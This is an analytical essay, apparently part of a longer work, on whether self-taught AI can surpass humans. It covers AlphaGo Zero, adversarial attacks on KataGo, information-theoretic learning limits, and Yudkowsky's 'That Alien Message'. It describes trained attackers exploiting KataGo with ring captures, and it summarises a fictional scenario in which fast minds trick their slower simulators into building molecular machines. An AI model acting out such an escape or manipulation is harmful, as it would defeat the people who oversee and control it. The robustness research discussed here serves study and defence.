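In self-play the opponent is as strong as the learner, so each side wins about half the games and each result provides about one bit of information. A beginner who wins 1% of her games against a champion gets only about 0.08 bits from each result. A scientist looking for a cure is more like the beginner, because the problem doesn't start at her level and get harder as she improves. Researchers have tried arranging tasks in order of difficulty, as Straka and colleagues did when they started the generals close together. But this requires somebody to know what the easier steps are, and often nobody knows them for an unsolved problem.

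Programs have performed well when one of these conditions was missing. Players of Generals.io lack full information, and MuZero learned Atari games without being given the rules. Most practical work lacks several of the conditions at once, so the game results are a much weaker guide to it.

### What people built into the programs

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected that it started with a great deal. He treats ability as the product of four things: the algorithms a learner starts with, the ways it represents the world, the knowledge it starts with, and its experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaGo Zero had the rules, the layout of the board, a method for exploiting the board's symmetry,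 and tree search, none of which it had learned. It also had convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detectors across the whole board, so that it can recognize a shape in one corner after learning it in another. The people who made these choices knew Go well, and the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors included Fan Hui, the European champion.

Marcus is right that AlphaGo Zero didn't start as a blank slate, but nothing on his list specifies which moves are good. Tree search alone can't explain the result, because almost all Go programs of the previous decade had used it, and none had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap until the original AlphaGo combined it with trained neural networks. People supplied the method but no examples of play above the human level, so AlphaGo Zero still refutes the rule that a learner must stop improving at that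 level.

Later experiments removed some of the built-in parts. The Generals.io program has no search, and MuZero's search doesn't use programmed rules. Marcus had expected a system that played both board games and Atari to need more built-in machinery than a program for only one of them. MuZero played both, though it kept tree search and added a component for learning the rules.

Convolution was useful but not essential. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that makes weaker assumptions than a convolutional one about which parts of the board are related. With 32,768 simulations a move, it played at about the level of the best humans. It was slower to train than a convolutional program and weaker for the same computation, as Marcus would have predicted. That disadvantage may have been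 temporary, since by 2026 the developers of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, had added support for transformers and described them as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation.

His objection is stronger when applied to sample efficiency. KataGo learns through self-play like AlphaZero, but its creator, David Wu, also built in some knowledge of Go. Its inputs mark stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, and in training it also predicts who will own each point. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attribute an efficiency gain of several orders of magnitude over earlier programs to all of KataGo's changes combined, including a better network and training process. So human knowledge can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs, even when it doesn't limit the learner's final strength.

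Marcus also gives good reason not to assume that the results extend to other fields. He argues that AlphaGo Zero's success is evidence for similar success in similar games, but weaker evidence the more a task differs from Go. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose, or say whether Black has more stones than White, but AlphaGo Zero would have needed retraining or new programming to do any of these.

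### How an amateur beat superhuman programs

Wang and colleagues also found a serious weakness in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

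The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this by changing when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

A new adversary trained against the patched program found a real flaw in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

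This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo running 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best professionals. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which would take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

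People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games. His opponent was a highly ranked bot running a custom version of KataGo. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have beaten several other leading Go programs with the same attack.

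Yet the adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in the records published as *Human games*.

### The defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other was the vision transformer, in case convolution was the cause. The table gives the results of new or retrained attackers. About 64 simulations a move are enough to make the standard KataGo superhuman in ordinary play.

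| Program under attack | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
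| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks are all variations on the ring. A person who understands the original can easily handle the variations, but KataGo's training didn't generalise to them.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any particular attack also took little compute, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has continued to train since then, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of its recent versions.

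Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. In self-play the opponent is always at the right level, but it also evaluates positions the same way, so neither side has much reason to explore a strategy that both misjudge. In theory, an ideal form of self-play converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit, but these programs did not reach one. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, as might the methods developed for poker and Stratego.

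AlphaZero probably shares the problem. Wang and colleagues report that another group attacked a replica of it and won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations a move. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) provides some evidence from other games. It describes attacks on self-play programs in small versions of poker and several other settings, where an attacker removes some of the program's available actions. Removing carefully chosen actions did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Unlike a Go player, however, this attacker can change the game itself.

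### What "superhuman" means

An Elo rating is a single number meant to describe a player's strength against every opponent. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so the adversary should rank far above KataGo, which ranks far above every professional. But the adversary loses to a novice. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no set of Elo ratings can describe them.

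Another measure, exploitability, is how much worse a program does against its best possible opponent than a perfect player would. If the players alternate colours, a perfect player wins at least half its games against anyone. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world, won only 2.7% of its games against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, where 50 is the worst possible score.

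The title of a post about these defeats, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, is fair if "superhuman" means beating anyone, including an opponent who has studied the program, but goes too far if it means beating people who play normally. KataGo does beat them, although its lead has limits. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using a trick of this kind. A commenter on the post wondered whether KataGo had one or two faults that more training would fix, or an endless supply. The later tests suggest something in between, with only a few kinds of fault but many variations of one of them.

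The no-ceiling claim depends only on the first meaning. A system could do better research than any scientist on average and still make mistakes that a student would catch. It is less certain that people could exploit such mistakes. Wang and colleagues had a fixed copy of KataGo that they could query without limit, and they used more than 2,000 GPU-days on the second adversary. Professionals and amateurs had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

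## What information theory allows a learner to infer

Yudkowsky relies on information theory for his claim that a machine could learn from less experience than people need. His one example is a limit on how much a learner can rule out with each bit. AlphaGo Zero is not evidence for this claim, because it needed millions of games to master Go.

### The half-mass limit

Suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next binary digit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 hold a share q of the probability mass. The others, with 1 − q, predict a 0. A learner with these beliefs expects a 1 with probability q. A 1 would eliminate the hypotheses that predicted 0, and a 0 would eliminate those that predicted 1, so the share of the mass that the learner can expect to eliminate is

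q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

This is 18% when q is 0.9, and it reaches its maximum of one half when q is 0.5.

A surprising digit can eliminate far more than half of a learner's probability mass. The lamp's owner in the earlier example thought there was an 80% chance that the neighbours' windows were lit. Seeing them lit eliminated 20% of her probability mass, but seeing them dark would have eliminated 80%. Her expected elimination was therefore 32%, which matches the formula.

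In the 2022 wording, which MIRI kept, each bit "can eliminate at most half the probability mass". If "bit" means a binary digit, that is true on average but not of every digit. Yudkowsky was more careful in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, where he wrote that one more bit "cannot be expected to" eliminate more than half. If "bit" means the unit of information, the 2022 wording is correct. An observation that the learner expected with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits and leaves a share p of the mass, so a one-bit observation eliminates exactly half. The choice of meaning makes little difference to his argument, because a learner can't count on seeing improbable digits.

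The limit allows fast inference because each answer can halve the number of remaining hypotheses. If a learner starts with a billion equally probable hypotheses and chooses each yes-or-no question so that half of the remaining hypotheses predict each answer, 30 answers are enough to identify the true one, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Sixty answers are enough for a billion billion hypotheses.

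But the questions have to be well chosen. If hypotheses with 99% of the remaining probability agree on the answer to each question, an answer provides only 0.08 bits on average, and the learner needs about 370 answers. If each question tests a single hypothesis, like trying the combinations of a lock one at a time, the learner needs about 500 million questions on average.

### Solomonoff induction

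Thirty answers were enough only because the true hypothesis was on the list. In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff greatly weakened that assumption by putting every computable hypothesis on the list. In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts a sequence of bits. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler hypotheses start with more. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The learner predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of all the programs' predictions, then updates the weights when it sees the actual bit.

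The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose that the shortest program that generates the true sequence is L bits long. This program never predicts wrongly, so the learner never eliminates it, and the probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence can't be lower than the program's starting weight of 2^−L. That probability is also the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on that the learner gave to each bit that actually came next. Taking logarithms gives

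log₂(1/p₁) + log₂(1/p₂) + log₂(1/p₃) + … ≤ L

Whenever the learner gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the corresponding term is at least 1, so this can happen at most L times. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the learner will guess wrong at most 1,000 times, even over billions of bits.

Solomonoff proved a version for sequences that are partly random in 1978. Let μₜ be the true probability that bit t is a 1, given the bits before it, and let Mₜ be the learner's estimate of that probability. Then

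E[ Σ (Mₜ − μₜ)² ] ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ)

Here E is the average over sequences that the true process might produce, Σ is the sum over all future bits, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error is at most about 347. If each of a learner's estimates were wrong by ten percentage points, the total would reach this limit after about 35,000 bits, so later estimates would have to be more accurate.

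No computer can carry out this method, because no general procedure can determine which programs will run forever without producing a prediction. Setting a time limit on each program removes that obstacle but leaves far too many programs to test. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, and the rules of chess alone take a few hundred bytes, or several thousand bits, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The guarantee also depends on the programming language, since a hypothesis that is short in one language may be longer in another. For any two languages, the difference in length never exceeds a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large compared with a short program.

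Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction only as an upper limit. In *That Alien Message* he offers to bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its sensory data efficiently. He is arguing against people who hear that a limit exists and assume it must be near human performance. He is right, since nothing in the mathematics puts the limit there.

### When data counts as evidence

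Data can distinguish between two hypotheses only if they predict different observations, so a camera can record millions of bits a second and still provide no evidence on a particular question. Ten thousand photographs of a sealed box cannot help decide between two accounts of its contents if the box would look the same either way. *That Alien Message* acknowledges this, and also that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version.

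When measurements are noisy, the amount of evidence depends on how large the predicted difference is compared with the noise. Suppose that one hypothesis predicts an average reading of 0 and the other an average of d. Each reading also has an independent random error that follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of s. The evidence that a reading x provides for the second hypothesis is the logarithm of how much more probable that hypothesis made it:

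(xd − d²/2) / s²

If the second hypothesis is true, x averages d, so a reading provides on average

d² / (2s²) nats

A nat measures the same thing as a bit but uses natural logarithms. It equals about 1.44 bits, and a nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) includes a proof of the minimum evidence that readings provide when one hypothesis predicts a Gaussian distribution and the other, true hypothesis shifts the average by d. The minimum holds whatever the shape of the true hypothesis's distribution.

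To go from even odds to 1,000 to 1, a learner needs ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of evidence. On average, about 13.8 × (s/d)² measurements provide that much. Because readings vary, a learner needs about 2.4 times as many to be 95% sure of reaching those odds.

| Difference between the predictions | Measurements for 1,000 to 1, on average | For a 95% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the noise | 14 | 33 |
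| A tenth of the noise | 1,400 | 3,300 |
| A hundredth of the noise | 138,000 | 326,000 |
| A thousandth of the noise | 13.8 million | 33 million |

For example, with a kitchen scale that has a random error of one gram, it would take about 1,400 weighings to tell whether a letter weighs 20 grams or 20.1. If the scale also always reads a tenth of a gram too high, and nobody knows this, even a million weighings won't show which weight is correct, because every weighing includes the same error.

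Intelligence can't reduce the number of weighings needed on that scale, but a cleverer experimenter could find a scale ten times as precise and would then need only 14. She might also notice that the two hypotheses differ in some way that is easier to measure, such as the number of sheets in the envelope. So a better thinker can learn more from a fixed number of experiments by choosing them well, and more from existing data by finding differences that other people missed. Even a hypothesis that starts with odds of a billion to one against it needs only four times as many measurements as one that starts at even odds.

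Sometimes a learner needs only a few more bits, but no instrument can supply them. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a much simplified model of air movement. The model had to predict the system's state after a period in which small errors grow by a factor of about ten trillion (e^30). Given a starting state measured to 10 bits of precision, it predicted no better than a model given no starting state. It would have needed more than 40 extra bits of precision. The model did learn the system's long-run, butterfly-shaped pattern, much as a person can know the climate without being able to forecast the weather for a day next year.

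### When computation runs out first

Encryption provides the clearest case of a learner that has enough information but lacks the computing power to use it. AES-256, a standard cipher, scrambles a message with a secret key of 256 bits. Suppose an attacker has a message and its encrypted version. Each encrypted bit eliminates about half of the wrong keys, so 256 bits leave, on average, about one wrong key besides the right one. Ten more bits reduce the chance that any wrong key remains to about one in a thousand. A few dozen bytes therefore determine the key, and Solomonoff induction, with unlimited computing power, would find it.

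A real attacker would have to search about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ keys. A billion computers, each testing a billion billion keys a second, would take more than 10⁴² years to try them all. The best general search method for a quantum computer would still need more than 10³⁸ steps, about the square root of the number of keys.

All this assumes that there is no shortcut for breaking the cipher. Cryptographers believe that good ciphers have none, but nobody has proved it, and a much better mathematician might find one. This particular cipher might therefore not resist a superintelligence, but the example still shows that a count of bits is a poor guide to what a learner can infer. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical study of learning from checked answers, also distinguishes the information delivered to a learner from the information the learner can use.

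Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small scale with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change at once according to a fixed rule. Each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. They trained a language model to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps of rule 30, a rule that is hard to run backwards. They hid up to five of the starting cells, so the model had to infer the hidden values from the part of the result it had already seen. The model eventually predicted as well as possible, but the computation needed to train it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if it had learned to try every combination of their values.

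Computation can limit what a learner predicts even when it has all the relevant information. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. He bases this on his own principle that almost all complicated processes carry out equally sophisticated computations. If the principle holds, neither a person nor an AI can systematically predict these processes faster than they run. He adds that every such process has "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that take much less work to predict, and that science mostly studies these.

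Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton to continue a run from its first half. The network was mostly right where the behaviour was simple and only roughly right where it was complicated. This is weak evidence for a general limit, because one small network's failure can't show that no shortcut exists. His principle is also a conjecture, although mathematicians have proved that some processes allow no large shortcut.

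Finzi and colleagues ran a more informative test on another automaton, rule 54. They compared models that predicted the state after 64 steps directly with models that first wrote out 15 intermediate states. The direct models did better when computing power was low. They appear to have learned which patterns travel along the row and what happens when those patterns collide, which let them make approximate predictions without running the rule. Above a certain amount of computing power, the models that wrote out intermediate states suddenly did better. A learner with limited computing power can therefore make approximate predictions by finding patterns, but their accuracy depends on the process.

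These limits apply to people as much as to machines, so they give no reason to expect AI to stop at the human level. A system with more computing power can search more keys and simulate more steps than a person can. But when the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even much more computing power only lets a system solve slightly larger problems. A machine that searches a trillion times faster than another can handle a key only about 40 bits longer in the same time.

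### Where a self-taught program's skill comes from

In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about anything else. Self-play appears to conflict with this rule, because AlphaGo Zero went from random play to a level above any human's while receiving only random numbers from outside during training.

The results of its games alone can't account for this. A win or a loss carries at most one bit, so the 4.9 million games of the three-day run carried at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. The results also contained no outside information, since the rules and the random numbers determined them.

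Search produced most of the training signal. The three-day run went through roughly a billion positions, and for each one the search gave the network a set of improved move probabilities to match. If each set provided just one bit of correction, together they would provide about 200 times as much information as the game results could. The search derived these corrections from the rules of the game, which took trillions of steps of computation.

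A learner can also do this without search. The Generals.io program learned only from the results of its games, and the results of about 55 million games could carry at most about 55 million bits. Its computation went into playing the games.

The paradox disappears once the learner's computing power is limited. Shannon's theory sets no such limit, and without one the rules of chess already contain perfect play. A short program could follow every line to the end of the game and choose the best move, as Finzi and colleagues point out, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, which makes it a much longer and less accurate description of how to play than that program, but it finishes in a fraction of a second. Training used a great deal of computation once to produce a network that needs much less for each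 move.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for what such a learner gains, which they call epiplexity. Take some data X and a limit on computing time. Among all programs P that can predict the data within that time, find the one with the smallest total of

length of P + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data for someone who already has the program. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and it measures the structure that a learner with that much time can find in the data. The second term measures what still looks random to that learner. A list of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every toss is 50–50") does as well as any other. The output of a good random-number generator also has almost none for a learner without the key, even though a short program produced it.

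To estimate epiplexity, the researchers train a neural network and record how its prediction error falls. A rough estimate is the area between the error curve and its final level. The area is large when the network keeps improving for a long time, and small when it learns everything at once or learns nothing. They applied a more exact version of this method to three cellular automata with equally short rules. The network learned rule 15 almost immediately. It made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to it. It kept improving on rule 54, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

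So computation from known rules can produce useful structure, but it can also produce only apparent noise. Go has many patterns that carry over from one position to another, while breaking a good cipher seems to have none. Mathematics and computer programs also have exact rules, but a system learning through self-play may not find patterns to learn in every part of them. Finzi and colleagues also say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee usefulness, since the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to the task at hand.

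Knowledge of the world is different because it can't be deduced from known rules. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) has a theorem about an agent that behaves optimally in an environment picked at random. With n situations and m possible actions in each, there are mⁿ ways to behave, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. The agent's behaviour therefore contains n log₂ m bits of information about its environment. With 1,000 situations and four actions, that is 2,000 bits, so an agent that could learn only from pass-or-fail trials would need at least 2,000 trials. Real environments have regularities, and an agent that already knew some of them could need fewer trials, but it would have had to get that knowledge from earlier observation, its own or somebody else's.

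### Bits per episode

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a verifiable reward, meaning one set by an automatic check such as a program's tests. In each attempt at a task, called an episode, a model may write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before the check marks the attempt as a success or a failure, and that result carries at most one bit of information.

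Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In pre-training, predicting each token can provide up to about 16 bits of information at the start, and about 3 once the model has learned to predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a task that takes a million tokens yields a hundredth of that per token. Ord concludes that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. As with the results of games, an attempt provides a full bit only when the model succeeds about half the time.

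Ord makes clear that these figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less from either method. Developers can get more information from an episode by giving partial credit. Some bits are also more valuable than others, because whether a program works usually matters more than the exact wording of a discussion board comment.

An experiment supports the estimate that reinforcement learning transfers little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a method that keeps the original network fixed and trains only a small add-on. The company trained a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt received a right-or-wrong verdict, which carries at most one bit, so the verdicts supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on had 3 million adjustable numbers, less than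 a thousandth of the full network, and it reached the same accuracy as training the whole network. Small add-ons fell behind full training on text prediction and similar tasks with a lot of data.

Thinking Machines makes the same count for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning after pre-training. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, close to AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero started from a random network and got the rest of what it needed from search, which corrected it at every move. R1-Zero had no such search and got the rest from its pre-training on trillions of tokens, mostly written by people.

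Reinforcement learning works surprisingly well given how little information it provides. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, notes that it often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. The post's explanation is that the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in pre-training concern details of wording irrelevant to it. A model that can sometimes do a task needs only a small adjustment to do it reliably. On this account, reinforcement learning can't teach a language from nothing, because that takes far too many bits, and a model that never succeeds at a task gets no useful signal.

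The post supports this by comparing reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation provides a signal for every token, so a simple count of bits would favour it, but the post reports, without giving measurements, that it works less well in practice. The post also overstates how clean the reinforcement learning signal is, since a verdict on an attempt doesn't identify which of several thousand tokens led to the success, and a model may need many attempts to find out. It also wrongly groups AlphaZero with the Atari programs as systems that had to learn everything from sparse rewards. That description fits the Atari programs that learned from the score alone, but AlphaZero also had its search.

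Ord suspects that the shortage of bits will limit the range of tasks models improve at more than how good they get at each one. He notes that reinforcement learning has taken programs straight past human level on narrow tasks, but that DeepMind's early Atari programs usually got worse at one game after training on another. Pre-training, by contrast, improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted. If he is right, models will improve most on the tasks that developers choose to train, and the game results will predict progress on those tasks better than progress in general ability.

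The calendar time required depends on how long an episode lasts. If each episode were a month-long project that depended on events in the outside world, 5.3 million of them would take more than 400,000 years one after another. Finishing them in a month would require running all 5.3 million projects at the same time.

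## Thought experiments and tests on inferring physics from little evidence

Information theory allows for learners far better than people, but it doesn't show how much physics they could infer from little data. Yudkowsky made a definite claim about this in *That Alien Message*, and a physicist tried to refute it fifteen years later. A few groups have since trained language models only on old books. These models could help test whether a machine can repeat Einstein's step from the physics of his time to a new theory of gravity.

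### Decoding another universe

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of 256. People record each change as a binary digit, and after a month and a half they have about 4.2 million digits. Each group of 32 digits resembles the groups next to it, and the sequence roughly repeats every 512 groups, so people conclude that the groups form a grid with 512 columns and 256 rows.

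After years of analysis, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as the state of a cellular automaton. To check that they aren't just fitting theories to the data, researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 digits fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. A third grid arrives after another ten years and shows how the movements are changing, and physicists have to revise their laws. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as expected.

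The grids turn out to come from dim-witted aliens whose computer is simulating the Earth. People learn the aliens' psychology, get onto their network and trick one of them into mixing the chemicals for molecular machines. From the time the aliens start talking to them, this takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the aliens.

The people in the story think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, and they also learn more from each observation. The second advantage depends heavily on the first, because their speed gives a whole civilisation ten years to think about each picture, which makes up for the lack of data.

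Yudkowsky's fictional problem is easier than a real one because the digits arrive without noise and the people already have centuries of physics and mathematics from their own universe. He anticipates the objection about prior knowledge by arguing that minds that had never seen a three-dimensional space would still have invented the mathematics of projecting one onto a flat picture. That seems right for the mathematics, but it doesn't account for the people's experience of what physical laws tend to look like.

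### Considering a theory and believing it

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. General relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, would be "under direct consideration", although "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics. The superintelligence might even guess the theory from the first frame if the picture included a bent blade of grass.

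A computational physicist who blogs as titotal took this as a claim about what the superintelligence would believe. On his reading, it would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after seeing three frames of an apple, and would consider general relativity fairly likely after seeing one frame of an apple and one of some grass. He recognises that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the machine would come up with the equations, but he considers that worthless because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce them.

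A reasoner can list a theory without having grounds to believe it. Solomonoff induction includes general relativity among its hypotheses before any video is observed, but frames that fit general relativity and Newton's theory equally well don't change the relative odds of the two. If the shortest program for general relativity is 50 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, general relativity starts with about a quadrillionth of the weight given to Newton's theory, and a million identical videos would not change that ratio.

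Yudkowsky's wording fits the weaker claim better than it fits titotal's reading. But the weaker claim has more substance than the monkey example implies. A real system needs a short list of theories worth testing, and one that put general relativity on that list early could save years of research. Whether it would do so depends mainly on how well it searches among possible theories, and very little on what it learns from the apple.

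### What the frames contain

It takes at least three frames to show acceleration. Two positions give a speed, and a third shows whether the speed has changed. At 30 frames a second, gravity makes the apple travel about 11 millimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If each measured position has a random error of one millimetre, the error in that difference is about 2.4 millimetres, so the acceleration is clear.

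titotal accepts that a superintelligence could get this far and a little further. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre move more than those near its edge, some disappear on one side, and new ones appear on the other. A solid object in three dimensions explains all of this. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that the machine can make sense of the image file. That would be fairly easy for an uncompressed file, in which similar values recur every three bytes (for red, green and blue) and again at the end of each row. It would be much harder for ordinary compressed video, and practically impossible for an encrypted file.

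After that, each frame adds less. Once the machine knows that the apple accelerates steadily, it can predict almost all of the twenty-first frame from the first twenty. In Yudkowsky's story, too, the fourth picture adds little to the physics.

Steady acceleration also has many possible explanations. titotal suggests that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, that the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, that objects might have an unseen property like electric charge, or that things might simply accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that any sensible reasoner would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture, and that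 a planet is an obvious guess for anyone who has thought of masses attracting each other. This reply makes the planet a reasonable hypothesis but doesn't rule out alternatives such as the spaceship.

The spaceship helps Yudkowsky's case more than titotal allows. Einstein's work on gravity began in 1907 with the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. A machine that saw two apples fall side by side and wondered whether the camera was accelerating would be close to the same idea. It would still lack a rule for how matter curves space and time, and the apples' motion would not help it find one. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion in their predictions for a falling apple. Over the two centimetres that an apple falls from rest in three frames, the difference is smaller than an atom, and the machine could absorb it into its estimate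 of how strong gravity is.

### Two apples

Newton's theory does predict something that a camera might record in principle, which is that two apples attract each other. titotal considers apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

where G is the gravitational constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Dividing by the mass of one apple gives its acceleration, about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal leaves out this division, so his acceleration is more than ten times too small. He has the apples colliding after five days in empty space, when about 30 hours would be enough. His conclusion survives the correction.)

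In ten seconds each apple would move

½ × 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres

or 1.3 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. With a random error of one millimetre in each measurement, the signal is about 750,000 times smaller than the noise. By the formula for noisy measurements in the previous section, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 that the attraction exists would take about 8 × 10¹² independent measurements on average. At ten seconds each, one after another, they would take about two and a half million years. The apples would also have to float, because an apple that falls freely for ten seconds drops nearly 500 metres.

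Even that calculation assumes that the errors are random. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. If the air around a pair of apples tends to push them together, averaging more videos would give a more precise estimate that is still wrong. To remove the effect, somebody has to know about air and either remove it or shield the apples from it.

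Henry Cavendish solved the problem in 1798 by hanging small lead balls from a beam suspended by a wire, placing balls of about 160 kilograms near them, and enclosing the apparatus to keep out draughts. At a distance of about 23 centimetres, a ball that heavy produces some 7,500 times the acceleration in the apple example. The number of measurements needed falls with the square of the signal, so even with the same one-millimetre error, the number would drop from 8 trillion to about 140,000. The hanging beam improved the measurement much further, because it cancelled the Earth's pull and let the force act for minutes at a time.

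titotal concludes that intelligence can't replace observations suited to the question. He expects an AI to deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results, but not without them. The apple calculation supports him. A superintelligence could have designed Cavendish's experiment in a moment, but somebody would still have had to cast the lead.

### Light, background and simplicity

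Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim say that a superintelligence would learn more from the shadows, reflections, drops of water and colour of the sky in a real photograph than from the apple's motion. It might work out the laws of light from these details, and the laws of electromagnetism led Einstein to special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time without gravity. The spectrum of sunlight (its brightness at each wavelength) might similarly lead to quantum theory.

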